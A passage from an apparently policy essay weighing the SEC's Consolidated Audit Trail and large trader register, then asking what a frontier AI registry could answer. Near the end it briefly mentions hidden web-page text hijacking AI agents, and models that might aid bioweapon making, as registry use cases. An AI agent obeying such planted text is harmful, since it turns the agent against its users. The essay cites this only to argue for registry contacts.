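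Better Markets claims that the SEC could not have uncovered this misconduct without the CAT. That seems right for Stevenson, but the SEC has said only that its staff used the data. Three cases are very few for an agency that brings hundreds of enforcement actions a year. The SEC probably uses the CAT in many cases without mentioning it, but it has not published a count. It also still uses blue sheets.

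### Cases from the large trader register

There is even less evidence that large trader filings have led to cases. Apart from the few cases about failing to file Form 13H, no published SEC case appears to have started with the form or to describe it as important to the investigation.

The register may still be useful. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that the rule was meant to help staff reconstruct market events as well as investigate. A large trader's number is one field in a blue sheet response, so the SEC would have little reason to mention it in an announcement. The form also shows how the companies in a trading group are related, which the CAT does not record.

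The register's main value may therefore be as a directory. If prices collapse, the SEC knows which big firms to call and who owns them. Still, after 15 years and thousands of filings a year, the SEC should be able to name at least one case or market review in which the forms mattered. Without an example, it is hard to answer the brokers who want the SEC to cut back the rule.

### Reconstructing market events

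Supporters of the CAT usually cited the Flash Crash as the reason to build it. Its first major test was the trading frenzy in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. In January 2021 the company's shares rose from under $20 to a brief high of $483. On January 28 several brokers stopped customers from buying more, and many investors suspected a conspiracy to protect hedge funds that had bet against the stock.

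SEC staff used CAT data, among other sources, in the report they published that October. They found that the number of accounts trading GameStop daily had risen from under 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on January 27. They also found that the hedge funds' purchases to close their bets were only a small part of total buying, and that the price stayed high after the effect of those purchases should have worn off. Both findings were evidence against the popular theory that those purchases had caused the price rise.

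Blue sheets could have supplied the executed trades, but staff would have needed responses from every broker whose customers traded the stock. The CAT did not yet contain customer information, so staff could count accounts more easily than people. This mattered little because staff wanted to know what kinds of traders had moved the price, not who each one was.

Even with the data in one place, the GameStop review took more than eight months, while the SEC and the futures regulator had finished their Flash Crash report in under five. The comparison is imperfect because the GameStop report covered more subjects, including how brokers pay for the settlement of trades. But it suggests that agencies still need time after collecting records to interpret them and agree on what to publish.

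### Writing rules from data that outsiders cannot check

In December 2022 the SEC used CAT data in four proposals to change how the stock market works. The most disputed proposal, the Order Competition Rule, would have sent many individual investors' orders to an auction before a large trading firm could fill them. The SEC estimated from CAT data that investors were losing about $1.5 billion a year because trading firms did not have to compete for each order.

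SIFMA, the brokers' association, objected that nobody outside the government could check such figures. In February 2023 it requested anonymized data under the Freedom of Information Act. According to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, the SEC put the request on its "complex track" and said it would not begin work for at least three years, by which time it expected to have finished the rules. SIFMA argued that courts require an agency to publish the data behind a proposal in a form that allows meaningful comment, and offered to help design a secure way to do so.

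SIFMA's objection had merit, even though SIFMA was defending its members' business and some of the firms that stood to lose most from the auctions were brokers. The $1.5 billion estimate depended on many choices, such as which sample to use. The SEC had published its methods and summary tables, so critics could challenge its assumptions, but they could not rerun the calculation with a different sample or look for mistakes in the data.

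Removing names would not fully disguise the largest firms, so it would be better to let approved researchers use the data in a secure room and publish only results that an official has checked, as the Census Bureau does with confidential business records. The dispute became less urgent in June 2025, when the SEC dropped two of the four proposals, including the auctions. It had adopted the other two in 2024.

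### Whether the benefits justify the cost

No public study appears to have put a dollar value on the CAT's benefits. When the SEC approved the system in 2016, it described the expected benefits mostly in words. In its March 2026 funding order, the SEC analyzed the costs in detail but wrote that it was not reconsidering the decision to create the system. According to the law firm Katten, the SEC asked in April, as part of a broader review already under way, whether the CAT is necessary or whether existing sources could replace it. The SEC also asked which uses the system must support. CEI, a free-market think tank, replied that a better question was how the CAT exceeds the SEC's powers and threatens Americans' rights.

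Better Markets defends the cost most directly, comparing the CAT's budget with the securities industry's 2024 pre-tax income of more than $75 billion and with capital markets worth over $100 trillion. This shows that the industry can afford the CAT without showing that its benefits justify the cost.

Better Markets' comparison with fraud losses is more relevant. Federal courts sentenced offenders in 202 securities and investment fraud cases in 2025, with a median loss of $3,741,264. Multiplying the two gives about $756 million. Better Markets reasonably adds that the true total was probably higher, because a few very large frauds would raise the average above the median. The CAT's 2026 budget is $156 million, so it would have to prevent losses equal to about 21 percent of the $756 million to offset its cost.

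However, the CAT can do little about the many investment frauds that involve fake funds or false promises and never produce a suspicious trade on an exchange. The calculation also leaves out what brokers spend on reporting, which made up most of the $1.7 billion a year that the SEC estimated for the whole industry in 2016. Even if only half of that $1.7 billion were additional, it would exceed the entire $756 million.

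The three cases that Better Markets cites involved about $49 million in alleged profits, less than a third of the CAT's budget for one year. Judging the CAT by that figure alone would be unfair, because the database may deter some people from breaking the law, and investors benefit when they trust the market. Nobody has measured either effect. Schiffrin, who also signed the Better Markets letter, argued in 2025 that the industry opposes the CAT because it makes the SEC's cases stronger. That may be partly true, but even SIFMA, the brokers' association, wants to keep a central database. SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to replace blue sheets for stocks and listed options with a secure, central request-and-response system, which regulators would use to identify the accounts behind trading they had flagged in the CAT.

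A central record of orders therefore seems worth having, mainly because blue sheets cannot show spoofing or follow an order across markets. It is much less clear that the record needs to be so large. The SEC could settle some of this by publishing each year how many investigations began with a CAT search, how many used one later, and how often staff used each type of data. If investigators almost never looked at options market makers' quotes, for example, the SEC would have a good reason to stop collecting most of them.

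### Questions an AI registry could answer

Regulators can find insider trading and spoofing because these offenses are already defined and leave patterns in millions of similar records. A registry of frontier AI would have neither advantage. It might hold a thousand entries from 50 developers, and a model with unusual figures might just be larger or newer than the rest. Too few models are known to be dangerous to show officials what to look for.

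Two developers could each report a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on the same type of chip. One model might be able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, while the other refuses or is unable to. Their entries could be identical except for the test results, which come from people who examined the models. A registry can record that someone ran a test and what the result was, but officials cannot work out that result from the other fields.

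A registry would be much better at simple factual questions:

| Question | Could a registry answer it? | What else officials would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained this model? | Usually, if the model is registered | Tests to match copies that someone has altered |
| Which rules apply to it? | Mostly, from compute, revenue and place of release | A legal decision in unclear cases |
| Who must hear about a serious fault? | The developer, yes; its customers, only if they register too | The developer's customer list |
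| Has a developer failed to file? | Sometimes | Reports from cloud companies and chip sellers |
| What caused an accident? | Rarely | Logs from the developer and the deployer |
| Is the model dangerous? | No | Tests, and evidence of how people use it |

For example, if a developer reports a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe, officials can see that the developer must notify the European Commission but that California's law does not cover the model. If researchers find that hidden text on a web page can take over agents built on that model, they can use the registry to find someone to call that night. Like looking up a large trader after a crash, these uses require current entries but no sophisticated analysis.

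Governments have so far used AI filings in equally simple ways. China's internet regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included services that had skipped the required filing. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the agencies' inventories in 2023 to count about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but found most of the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. The Commerce Department treated its January 2024 survey of developers as a pilot for its proposed quarterly reporting rule. No government appears to have said publicly that a registry filing led it to discover a dangerous model.

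Filings could also improve the rules. If developers had to report every model above 10^25 operations, a legislature choosing between thresholds of 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 could see how many developers each would cover. The SEC, which had no such data, predicted 400 large traders and eventually got thousands.

SIFMA's objection would apply more strongly to rules based on these filings, because there are so few developers. If only two companies train models of a certain size, each can subtract its own figure from a published total and learn its rival's. The agency could publish the number of models in broad ranges and let outside researchers check the rest in a secure room. If it cannot share the evidence for a costly rule even in that way, it should look for other evidence before adopting the rule.

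An AI agency should also start recording how it uses the registry from the first day. Each time officials rely on an entry, they could note which fields they used and for what decision. After two years the agency would know, for instance, whether officials had needed the amount of training data or only the emergency contact, and could drop the questions nobody used.
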